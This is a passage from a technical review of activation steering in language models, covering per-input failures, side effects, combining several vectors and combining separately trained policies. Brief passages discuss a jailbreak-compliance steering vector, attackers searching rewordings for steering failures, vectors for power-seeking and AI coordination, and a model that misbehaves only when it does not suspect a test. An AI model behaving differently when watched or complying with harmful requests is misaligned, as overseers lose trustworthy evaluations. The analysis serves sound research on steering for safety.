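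Size did seem to help with a related method, which replaces the activations at one layer with activations recorded after five examples. It worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with 13 billion parameters or more, and less consistently in smaller ones. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, which used successive sets of perpendicular vectors, the later sets stayed closer to the first in accuracy in larger models, which suggests that larger networks have more directions that work.

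Steering therefore still works in models of up to about 70 billion parameters, at least for simple concepts and when the layer and strength are chosen for the model. It may still weaken somewhat with size. The best evidence for this is the false-fact experiment, which was crude, and the weaker effects in three of the four families in the audit of 17 models, which used a less thorough search for the large models. There is even less evidence that steering gets easier, since the steady part of the Pythia result is a prediction. Nobody has a formula for predicting how well steering would work in a model ten times larger.

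None of these comparisons varies the amount of reinforcement learning. The Pythia and Qwen3 models tested were versions from before that stage, while all three Llama 2 chat models had been through it. The closest thing to a test is still *AntiPaSTO*'s comparison of training stages in OLMo-3-7B, where the score rose after reinforcement learning in one branch and fell in the other. The highest score was 6.4, about a fifth of what the same method achieved in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the base model scored zero. These effects are too small to show whether heavy reinforcement learning makes a policy harder to steer.

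## Steering that fails on some inputs or changes other behaviour

The comparisons across model sizes mostly report averages over many prompts. Anyone who relies on a steering vector also needs to know how often it fails on individual prompts, and what else it changes when it works. Researchers have measured both, mostly on small open models.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made the first systematic study of how steering varies from one input to the next. They used 40 sets of two-option questions, most of them about a model's traits and opinions. For each question they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the trait, minus its score for the other answer, and recorded this difference at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of the best-fitting line is the question's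 steerability, s. If s is negative, the input is anti-steerable, meaning that adding the vector makes the trait less likely. The anti-steerable fraction of n inputs is

(number of inputs with sᵢ < 0) / n.

The slope for a whole set of questions is exactly the average of the individual slopes, so opposite effects cancel. Here are two invented vectors, each tried on ten inputs:

| | Slopes for the ten inputs | Average | Anti-steerable |
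|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 2.4, 2.1, 1.9, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, −0.4, −0.9, −1.5 | 0.75 | 30% |
| Vector B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.75 | 0% |

Suppose the trait is honesty, and on the last input the honest answer already scores 1 higher than the dishonest one, which gives it a probability of 73%. Adding vector A once lowers the difference to −0.5 and the probability to 38%, so a vector meant to prevent dishonest answers has made one more likely than not.

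Tan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Every behaviour had some anti-steerable inputs, on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In several datasets, these made up almost half of the inputs. A fraction of 10% or 20% is easier to miss than one near half, which brings the median effect close to zero.

The format of the questions partly explained why steering worked better on some inputs than on others. The researchers had balanced the training data so that the answer showing the trait was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No. Steering still worked better towards A in some sets and towards B in others. These biases explained much of the variation between inputs in some sets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

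The vectors generalised better across changes to the prompt. Tan and colleagues made them with ordinary prompts, then tested them with added instructions for or against the trait. Steerability in the two settings had a rank correlation of 0.89 in the Llama model and 0.69 in the Qwen model, although average steerability was lower with the added instructions. Transfer also tended to be worse where the instructions changed the unsteered model's behaviour more. This matters because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

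### What predicts an unreliable vector

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs in the training activations, using 36 sets of such questions and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. One warning sign is poor directional agreement. Each pair of training prompts gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. Agreement is high if the difference vectors point roughly the same way as their average. If one pair gives (3, 1) and another gives (−1, 1), the average is (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the second pair's difference. Adding the steering vector then does not move activations along the direction that separates the two prompts in that pair.

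The other warning sign is poor separation along the steering vector between activations for answers that show the behaviour and activations for answers that don't. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with high agreement and clear separation. An operator can check both before steering, but can only use them to identify behaviours that are risky to steer, not the particular inputs on which steering will fail.

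Better-worded training prompts don't seem to fix the problem. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that the resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Braun argues that a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents some behaviours. Tan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since behaviours that were easier to steer in one of their two models tended to be easier to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), even though the models differed in size and training.

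### Whether the direction matters

A vector can also produce the right answer without being specific to the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested function vectors on English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model and present-to-past conversion in a Qwen model. The prompts contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat". The vector was meant to restore the correct answer. A score of 1 means it helped as much as copying in the activations from a correctly paired prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

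The researchers then replaced the function vector with four other directions of the same length. In Llama, the function vector scored 0.82 and the others scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the function vector scored 0.54, above a random direction (0.18) but below the other three (0.61 to 0.67).

Two of those three vectors are weaker evidence against specificity than they seem, because both came from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task and so could be expected to work. The third was the function vector for a different task. An operator who had tried only a random direction as a control would have wrongly concluded that the Qwen vector was specific, so tests on frontier models such as GLM-5 also need well-chosen control vectors.

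Both function vectors were also much longer than the typical difference between the activations for a correct prompt and a shuffled one, by a factor of 77 for Qwen and 26 for Llama. When scaled down to that typical length, they had almost no effect (0.007 and 0.017). When the researchers changed which output labels stood for which answers, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

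The effect of a different kind of edit did adapt to the input. Shih and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a list of moves and write down the state of a puzzle after each one. They then changed the state stored in the activations without changing the written text. In a Qwen model, the next state followed correctly from the altered one in 80% of cases for one puzzle and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for similar edits elsewhere in the activations. When they changed the upcoming move, the result changed to match.

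A function vector for the first puzzle also produced the intended next state 64% of the time, but only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the part of the activations that stored the state. Two interventions with fairly similar success rates can therefore work in different ways, and the one that changes a value the model later computes with is more likely to keep working when the context changes. It is unclear how often ordinary steering vectors change such a value, since the experiment covered only one task per model, chosen because steering had a strong effect there.

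### Side effects on 67 behaviours

Steering that changes the intended behaviour can also change others. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured this for 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and refusal, in three models. They kept only the steering vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, then applied each at five strengths that did not degrade the text. The 96 prompts ranged from coding problems to borderline-harmful requests. A separate language model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. The results form a matrix in which each entry Mᵢⱼ is the slope of behaviour j's score as steering towards behaviour i gets stronger.

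| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 | 1,676 | 1,562 |
| Average per steered behaviour | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Share of all possible side effects | 33% | 49% | 50% |

The median significant side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points, but in the two larger models the strongest 10% of these effects moved it by more than 0.75 points. Random directions moved it by about 0.007 points. The larger Gemma model had more side effects than the smaller one, but Ong and colleagues chose the layer and strengths separately for each model, so size may not be the reason.

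About 64% of the variation in the matrix follows a single pattern, in which replies become more elaborate and show more initiative, or become terser. Many vectors with different names evidently have partly the same effect. Overlap between the behaviours can't fully explain this, because the strongest pattern in unsteered replies accounted for only about 9% to 10% of the variation.

Steering one behaviour often affects a second differently from how steering the second affects the first. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The usual precaution of checking the cosine similarity between two vectors can't predict this difference, because the similarity is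 the same in both directions. Such checks explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's low similarity to the refusal vector was no evidence that steering with it would leave refusals unchanged.

Ong and colleagues' alternative forecast needs no steered text. They fitted a matrix W that predicts the activations at a later layer from those at the steering layer, and a linear probe rⱼ that reads behaviour j at the later layer. The predicted side effect of the vector vᵢ is then

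M̂ᵢⱼ = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ,

which need not be the same when i and j change places. For the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, this gave the right sign in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

The researchers call the side effects "largely predictable", which overstates their results. For behaviours whose side effects the method had no data on, the rank correlation between forecast and measurement was 0.35 to 0.39, while two halves of the measurements correlated at 0.83 to 0.91. Knowing which behaviours are easily disturbed was a better guide to the largest effects than the forecast was. The forecast is useful for deciding what to test first, but it can't replace testing. The measurements have a weakness too, since blind human ratings confirmed the judge model's ordering for only four of fifteen prominent behaviours.

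### Letting the strength depend on the input

Since no single coefficient suits every input, an obvious remedy is to vary it, as *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* did in late layers. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, do so at every layer, with a fixed direction d and a coefficient that is linear in the activations:

h′ = h + (c·h + b)d.

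Each layer has its own sensing vector c and constant b. Hsu and colleagues trained them on only ten examples per task while the rest of the model stayed frozen. On 11 tasks and four models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the method beat a fixed coefficient in nearly every case. It could also make one field of a structured answer more positive and another field of the same answer more negative.

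In principle, it could also steer anti-steerable inputs correctly, because the coefficient depends on the activations and can turn negative. The published accuracies are averages over 50 prompts per task, so they don't show whether this happens.

Varying the steering strength with the input is not enough by itself. An earlier input-adaptive method that Hsu and colleagues tried did no better than a fixed coefficient. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), which steers selected individual activations in Gemma-2-9B, replacing the adaptive strength with a fixed one lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. With a trained sensing vector, Hsu and colleagues could steer some tasks even along a random direction, though usually less well. Success then no longer shows that the direction represents the concept, because the sensing vector may account for much of the effect.

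A widely read result from November 2026 turned out to use the same method. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at maths without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, works through the edit. The small model tends to repeat the same lines until it runs out of space. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one looping and one productive in each, and took the difference between their average activations as a loop direction, u. It then edited the output matrix W of the feed-forward block in two layers. Each column wⱼ of that matrix is a vector that the block adds to the residual stream in proportion to an internal activation mⱼ. For 64 columns in each layer, Astra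 replaced wⱼ with

wⱼ − 6(u·wⱼ)u.

A column whose component along u was 1 now has a component of −5. Together, the edited columns add an extra (v·m)u to the residual stream, where vⱼ = −6(u·wⱼ). The edit is stored in the weights, and it adds a fixed direction, u, with a strength, v·m, that depends on the current activations.

Takehi and colleagues present the result as a language model editing weights by reasoning about them. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that it is activation steering with a clever choice of data. They improved on it by training a sensing vector for the same direction. Hsu has a stake in the comparison because he helped to develop that method, but Barry's algebra leads to the same conclusion. Barry also replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the columns and their strengths with a standard optimisation that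 took minutes. The resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test, and changed one-eighth as many weights.

As a side effect, the edit raised accuracy on an instruction-following test from 21% to 62%, because looping had been spoiling those answers too. However, 33% of the edited model's answers to the maths problems still hit the length limit, down from 93%.

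### Following the curve

Varying the strength still moves the activations along a straight line, which is a problem if the concept isn't laid out on one. The interpretability company Goodfire found that a language model's activations for the days of the week form seven clusters around a circle. For example, Monday could be at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1, with the other days evenly spaced around it. Adding the vector from Monday to Thursday would then move Monday forward exactly three days. Adding the same vector to Saturday should give Tuesday, but it gives a point more than twice as far from the centre as any real day, and the nearest day to that point is Friday.

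Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a curve through the model's normal activations. When they moved activations along it, the model's answers passed smoothly through the days in between. A straight line cuts through the middle of the circle, and moving along it made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours.

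Curved steering is a good remedy when the operator knows the shape of the curve. The calendar gives that shape for weekdays, but nobody has an equivalent for caution or honesty, and fitting a curve requires examples from along its whole length. Nobody has yet shown that curved steering works on the dispositions that matter most for safety.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting a model is often as effective as steering it. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that scores how well methods introduce 500 concepts into a model's replies, prompting outperformed the early steering methods. *Steer Like the LLM* (May 2026) reported that a steering method trained to imitate the effect of a prompt outperformed both prompting and LoRA fine-tuning on AxBench, on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. However, the steered answers from the smaller model were noticeably less relevant to the question.

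AxBench can reward that exchange. Each reply gets marks from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the total is their harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

A fluent reply that expresses the concept fully but barely addresses the question scores 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A fluent, relevant reply that expresses the concept only partly gets the same score, though most users would much prefer it.

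In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma-2 models. They plotted how strongly each method expressed the concept against a combined measure of its side effects. No activation-steering method, including the one from *Steer Like the LLM*, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without having worse side effects. When the instructions were in other languages, steering often kept its intended effect, but relevance and fluency suffered more than in English. The comparison is limited because it applied every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, and the best layer usually differs between models.

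*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that prompting still did better than a new steering method on AxBench, but worse on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models tested. A model can easily mention a subject when asked, but telling it to be truthful is probably less effective because it may not be able to identify which of its answers are false.

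How steering compares with fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. With ten examples per task, Hsu and colleagues' variable-strength steering matched or beat LoRA. A related approach takes the difference between the weight changes of two small fine-tuned models, one trained to show a behaviour and one its opposite. According to *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, adding this difference to a model's weights can change traits such as sycophancy, and often generalises further than activation steering.

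### What failure rate each use can tolerate

A researcher testing whether a direction influences behaviour at all can use a vector that fails on a third of inputs, as long as control vectors do clearly worse. A company steering a chatbot's tone might accept failures on a few percent of inputs, since users can see them and ask again.

A steering vector that fails on some inputs can still be useful in safety testing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, and a vector meant to remove the suspicion fails in 30% of cases. The test will then find misbehaviour in 1.4% of cases, and a tester who knows the failure rate can correct for it. Side effects are a worse problem, because a vector that also makes the model more cautious or more reckless changes the behaviour being measured.

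Agents that act over many steps need a much lower failure rate per step. If a single steering failure spoils a 200-step task and failures are independent, a failure rate of 0.1% per step spoils 18% of tasks. Keeping the share of spoiled tasks below 1% requires a rate of about 0.005% per step.

Some people will look for inputs on which a vector meant to block dangerous requests fails. With a 1% failure rate, someone who tries 100 independent rewordings has a 63% chance of getting through, compared with 1% if the failure rate is 0.01%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker learns from each one, so even a 0.01% failure rate may be too high.

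Demonstrating such rates takes many trials. If a vector never fails in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Hsu and colleagues used 50 prompts for each task, and even a perfect score on those would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

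## Adding several steering vectors at once

Most practical uses of steering require changing more than one behaviour. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, give the example of a therapy chatbot that should be warm towards patients without agreeing with everything they say. The maze agent's two vectors worked when added together, but both favoured the same turn at the fork. Researchers have since combined vectors for less compatible behaviours in language models, with mixed results. Some failures result from the angles between the vectors, and others from how later layers process their sum.

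### The angles between vectors

Suppose that every steering vector has length 1 and the operator adds them with coefficients α₁, α₂ and so on. The total push along vector i is then

αᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} αⱼ cos θᵢⱼ,

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between vectors i and j. The first term is the push the operator wanted, and the rest is what the other vectors contribute.

*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these angles for five conversational tones in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The cosine between the "concise" and "expert" vectors was −0.45. If both coefficients are 1, the push along each vector is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, little more than half of what the operator asked for. The cosine between "casual" and "empathetic" was 0.46, so the same coefficients give a push of 1.46 along each. Adding the casual vector alone gives a push of 0.46 towards empathy.

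Unequal lengths make this worse. In the same model, the vectors for a set of personality traits differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8. If the concise vector were 2.8 times as long as the expert vector, adding both would give a push of 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 along the expert direction, making the model less expert.

Steering vectors for related concepts disturb each other because their directions are far from random, not because the activation space lacks room. Two random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√d, which is 1/64 in the 4,096 dimensions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With ten random directions, the other nine contribute to each one with random signs, which adds up to about √9/64, or 0.05. It would take about 870 random vectors to disturb each other as much as the casual vector alone disturbs the empathetic one. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis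 for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts can't all stay perpendicular in two dimensions. A network with more concepts than dimensions has the same problem, but the disturbance can still be tiny for the few vectors an operator adds.

Even when steering vectors are perpendicular, though, their combined length limits how many can be added. The sum of k perpendicular vectors, each of length r, has length r√k. The largest push that Wu, Zhao and Chen measured in their Qwen3 models, as a fraction of the activations' length, was 0.27. Ten perpendicular pushes of that size would have a combined length of 0.85 times that of the activations, which may well be outside the steering window.

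Later layers can also combine perpendicular vectors in ways that the angles between them don't predict. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, x + y − 1), with x and y both starting at 0. If one vector adds 1 to x and another adds 1 to y, either vector alone leaves the unit at 0, but together they raise it to 1. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports a similar interaction in OLMo-2 models. Copying the internal representation of an instruction into two layers at once improved the rank of the correct token far more than copying it into either layer alone.

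### Two studies that seem to disagree

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined vectors for a reply's language, its conciseness, and compliance with harmful requests (jailbreaking). They used four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and added each vector at a layer and strength that had worked well for it alone. They scored each combination by the harmonic mean of its success on each property and the replies' relevance to the question, so a failure on any one of these greatly lowered the score. They compared the results with those of a prompt that asked for the same properties.

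The language and jailbreak vectors together did better than the prompt on average in all four models, most clearly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. All three vectors together also did better than the prompt, though results varied more between languages. The language and conciseness vectors together generally did worse than the prompt.

Kang and colleagues conjecture that vectors need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. All three pairs had cosines close to zero, but language and conciseness overlapped slightly in late layers. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the jailbreak vector weakened language steering only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it. This is suggestive, but there are only three pairs, and the choice of baseline may explain the ranking just as well. Prompting was easy to beat whenever the combination included jailbreaking,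 because the models often refused when a prompt asked them to comply with a harmful request, but it did better than steering in the one combination without jailbreaking.

The results were worse in Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, which covered 36 writing styles in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers first tuned a vector for each style, then tried five ways of applying two at once. A judge model scored each reply out of 100 for how strongly it showed the styles and, separately, for coherence. The researchers treat a coherence score below 75 as a sign of damaged text. The table gives the change in style score compared with using each vector alone.

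| Method | Qwen: change in style | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in style | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Add at different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the tuned vectors | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

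Every method weakened the styles, and only the two that averaged the vectors at equal length kept the text coherent. With four vectors, most methods produced text that showed no sign of the requested styles or showed their opposites.

The tuning probably accounts for some of this. For each style, the researchers had picked the strongest effect that kept coherence at 75 or above, so many vectors may already have been near the top of their steering windows. Adding two at full strength could easily exceed those windows. Averaging the tuned vectors halves their strength only if both have the same best layer. Otherwise the researchers added both at full strength, which may be why the text still suffered. The equal-length methods ignore the tuned strengths and give each of two vectors about the average natural length of the vectors at that layer. Tuning had tried coefficients up to about five times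 a vector's natural length, so weaker steering may explain some of the lost style. Subbiah and colleagues suspect that the strength needs retuning whenever the number of vectors changes.

Their test of different layers was also limited. They considered only layers 16 and 20, and when two styles had the same best layer, they moved one vector by a single layer. Kang and colleagues judged success mainly against prompting, and a combination can beat a prompt even if each vector works less well than it did alone. The two studies are therefore more compatible than their conclusions suggest, since both allow that vectors can be combined, usually with some loss of effectiveness.

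Prompting isn't a reliable alternative either. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) found that models struggle to follow prompts that set two qualities at once, even when the qualities seem independent. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the behaviours rather than the vectors. For example, an expert answer usually needs some length, however the operator tries to shorten it.

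### Cancelling the overlap in advance

An operator who knows the angles can correct for them. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, collect the cosines in a table called the Gram matrix, G. If the list w holds the pushes the operator wants, using w as the coefficients delivers Gw. Using

α = G⁻¹w

instead delivers GG⁻¹w, which is exactly w. To push towards "casual" by 1 without any push towards "empathetic", the coefficients are 1.27 and −0.58. The push along the first vector is then 1.27 − 0.58 × 0.46 = 1, and along the second it is −0.58 + 1.27 × 0.46 = 0.

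Pan and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that answered questions about climate change. They steered it towards one of four values at a time, such as accuracy or social justice. Judges compared each steered reply with an unsteered one and chose the one that emphasized a given value more. The net effect is the steered replies' win rate on the target value minus their average win rate on the other three.

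| Vectors and method | Wins on the target value | Wins on the other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average differences, plain addition | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Average differences, corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Probe directions, plain addition | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 |
| Vectors at separate layers | 50.6% | 49.1% | 1.5 |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, and roughly doubled it for vectors made in two other ways. But the figures, where a share of 50% means no change, don't fit the geometric explanation well. Plain addition should have spilled heavily into the other values, since the cosines between vectors of this type were 0.70 to 0.85 in a related 8-billion-parameter model, yet the judges saw almost no spillover. The correction should have left the other values alone, but it pushed them down, and most of the gain came from that. The probe directions were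 already nearly perpendicular, yet they did no better than the entangled vectors did before correction.

The correction also requires larger coefficients when vectors are very similar. Ogasawara and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between vectors for coordinating with other AI systems and for seeking power. If that correlation is the cosine, moving along one vector without the other takes coefficients of about 4.1 and −3.6. The resulting vector is twice as long as either original, so it uses up more of the steering window.

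Their own method describes each activation by one coordinate per trait. It then sets the coordinates to the desired values, whatever they were before, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. They worked mostly with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and tried to lower sycophancy while raising warmth:

| | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy only | 46.0% | 26.5% |
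| More warmth only | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, adding in the new coordinates | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, setting the new coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The new method recovered some of the lost warmth, but the model was still much less warm than before steering. Ogasawara and colleagues think that warmth and sycophancy are partly inseparable. The next-to-last row is puzzling because adding α to one of the new coordinates and converting back gives h + αuⱼ, where uⱼ is the trait's original vector, which is the same as ordinary addition. The improvement from 30% to 42% must then come from some other difference between the two runs, such as the strengths used. Setting a coordinate is different because the amount added depends on the activation's starting value.

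Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, rotates the activations instead of adding to them. It first finds the small subspace that contains the vectors for all the chosen traits. For each token, it reads the activation along each trait's direction and gives the trait a weight only if the reading is negative:

gₖ = max(0, −h·bₖ),

where bₖ is the direction of trait k. The part of the activation inside the subspace then turns to point along Σ gₖbₖ and keeps its length. The part outside stays the same. An optional extra push strengthens traits that the rotation alone barely moves.

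ORBIT scored higher than plain addition in 16 of 18 comparisons, which covered three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and one, two or three traits at a time. The largest gains were on personality traits such as humour and deception. For pairs of these traits in the smallest model, a judge's scores averaged 1.76 out of 10 without steering, 2.50 with plain addition and 4.03 with ORBIT. With three conversational tones at once, plain addition raised the average score in every model, but Ghasemi and colleagues' measure of balance was negative, meaning at least one tone failed to improve. ORBIT's balance was positive in all three models, but only +0.02 in the smallest.

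It isn't clear how much of ORBIT's advantage comes from handling the angles better. ORBIT acts at every layer, while plain addition can be used at only a few layers before the text deteriorates. The advantage was also smaller for the tones, whose conflicting angles motivated the method, than for the personality traits.

Other evidence suggests that perpendicular vectors don't guarantee independent control. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, made the vectors for personality traits perpendicular, but changing one trait still affected others, and the steering sometimes became weaker. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) found that steering one internal feature often affects many concepts, even though the features hardly interact. The effects of two such vectors could add up perfectly, and the operator would still get both sets of side effects.

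### One direction for four tasks, and a sum that does a third

The correction methods assume that a steering vector keeps its meaning when its length changes or another vector is added to it. In November 2026, Hewitt used common language models and ordinary steering goals to show that neither assumption is safe.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single direction v together with four coefficients, one for each of four tasks. One of the tasks is to write replies with negative sentiment. Adding α₁v steers the model towards only the first task, adding α₂v steers it towards only the second, and so on. Making the vector longer here gives a different behaviour rather than more of the same one.

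In the second, Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that steer towards different tasks. Their sum steers selectively towards a third, unrelated task. If adding directions combined concepts, the sum should have produced both original behaviours.

A few rectified units are enough to make this possible. Consider

b(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2),

where x is the coefficient. This equals 1 when x is 1, and 0 when x is 0, 2, 3 or 4. Replacing x with x − 1 moves the peak to 2. Four such groups of units, each connected to a different behaviour, would respond to one direction at four different lengths. The earlier unit that stays at 0 until both vectors are present shows how a sum can trigger something that neither vector triggers alone. A large network has an enormous number of units, and gradient descent can search for a direction that exploits them. Hewitt's vectors needn't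 work through exactly this mechanism.

### Are trained vectors a fair test?

One objection is that these vectors may not correspond to anything the model uses in ordinary text, because Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors with the required behaviour. A vector made by averaging differences between real activations, or taken from a sparse autoencoder, might behave better.

Hewitt disagrees that vectors made by averaging activations are more natural than vectors trained by gradient descent. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and the trained vectors steer better while damaging the text less. Hewitt accepts that a definition of "natural" that supports the distinction may exist, but thinks anyone who believes the distinction matters should state that definition precisely, defend it, and show that it excludes the counterexamples.

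Some evidence supports this reply. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* that average-difference vectors are not pure concepts either, because they tend to mix several concepts and matters of style in one direction. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between individual pairs to separate these ingredients, and the separated ingredients had more distinct effects. Ordinary vectors also show a milder form of the first counterexample. For example, the probe vector for eagerness to use tools switched a 35-billion-parameter model to a different behaviour at high coefficients.

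The objection is stronger against the second counterexample. No study discussed here found that adding two ordinary vectors produced an unrelated third behaviour, though the studies did find weaker effects, damaged text and side effects. This is limited reassurance, because most of them measured only the intended behaviours and text quality, and could have missed an unexpected behaviour.

Hewitt refutes the general rule that any direction which steers well will keep its meaning at other lengths and in combination. An operator therefore can't test v₁ and v₂ separately and infer that v₁ + v₂ is safe. The experiments don't refute the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, and Hewitt says that some directions may be truly linear. They also don't show how often vectors made for ordinary purposes fail in this way, since searching for exceptions gives little evidence of how common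 they are.

The naturalness defence also does not apply to some of the vectors that matter most here, those that reproduced much of the gain from reinforcement learning, because they too were trained by gradient descent. Anyone combining a trained vector for mathematics with one for caution would have to test the sum directly.

### How many combinations need testing

The number of tests grows quickly. With k vectors, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which grows roughly as k², and 2ᵏ combinations if each vector can be on or off:

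| Vectors | Pairs | Combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 |

Testing every pair of vectors can miss interactions that appear only when three or more are added together. For example, suppose a unit computes max(0, x + y + z − 2) and each of three vectors raises a different input by 1. The unit stays at 0 when any two of the vectors are added and turns on only when all three are.

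Ghasemi and colleagues ran into this limit with only 13 personality traits. They tested every pair and triple within a subset of five, but only 15 of the 78 possible pairs from the full set, because testing all the larger combinations would have taken too much computation. Showing that a failure rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials per combination, so testing every combination of ten vectors would take about 30 million trials, with each vector at a single strength.

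The number of configurations to test grows exponentially with the number of vectors if an operator wants to switch them on and off freely, and that freedom was much of the appeal of Turner's conjecture. An operator who always uses the same ten vectors at the same strengths has only one configuration to test.

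## Combining policies that were trained separately

A developer can train a specialist policy for each skill and then combine the specialists, instead of steering one policy in several ways. Reinforcement-learning researchers have long studied when such a combination is as good as a policy trained on everything at once. It usually isn't, and neural networks are not the cause. Developers of language models often combine the specialists' weights. There is much less theory about this method, and most of the evidence comes from experiments on small models.

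### Why the best policies don't add up

The value of a policy, written V^π, is the total reward it collects on average. Suppose there are two goals, each with its own reward. For any one policy, the value under the sum of the rewards is the sum of its two values, because the agent goes to the same places either way and collects both rewards there. For the best policies there is only an inequality:

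V*₁₊₂ = max_π (V^π₁ + V^π₂) ≤ max_π V^π₁ + max_π V^π₂ = V*₁ + V*₂.

On the left, one policy has to serve both goals, while on the right each goal gets its own best policy. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* that the same holds for the value of each single action and for any non-negative weighting of the rewards.

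In a small example, an agent stands at a fork with two one-way doors. The left door leads to a second fork between sites A and B, and the right door leads down a long corridor to site C. The episode ends when the agent reaches a site, and walking carries almost no penalty. Site A gives a reward of 1 under goal one, site B gives 1 under goal two, and site C gives 0.6 under each goal.

| First move | Best value for goal one | Best value for goal two | Sum | Most the agent can earn from both goals |
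|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

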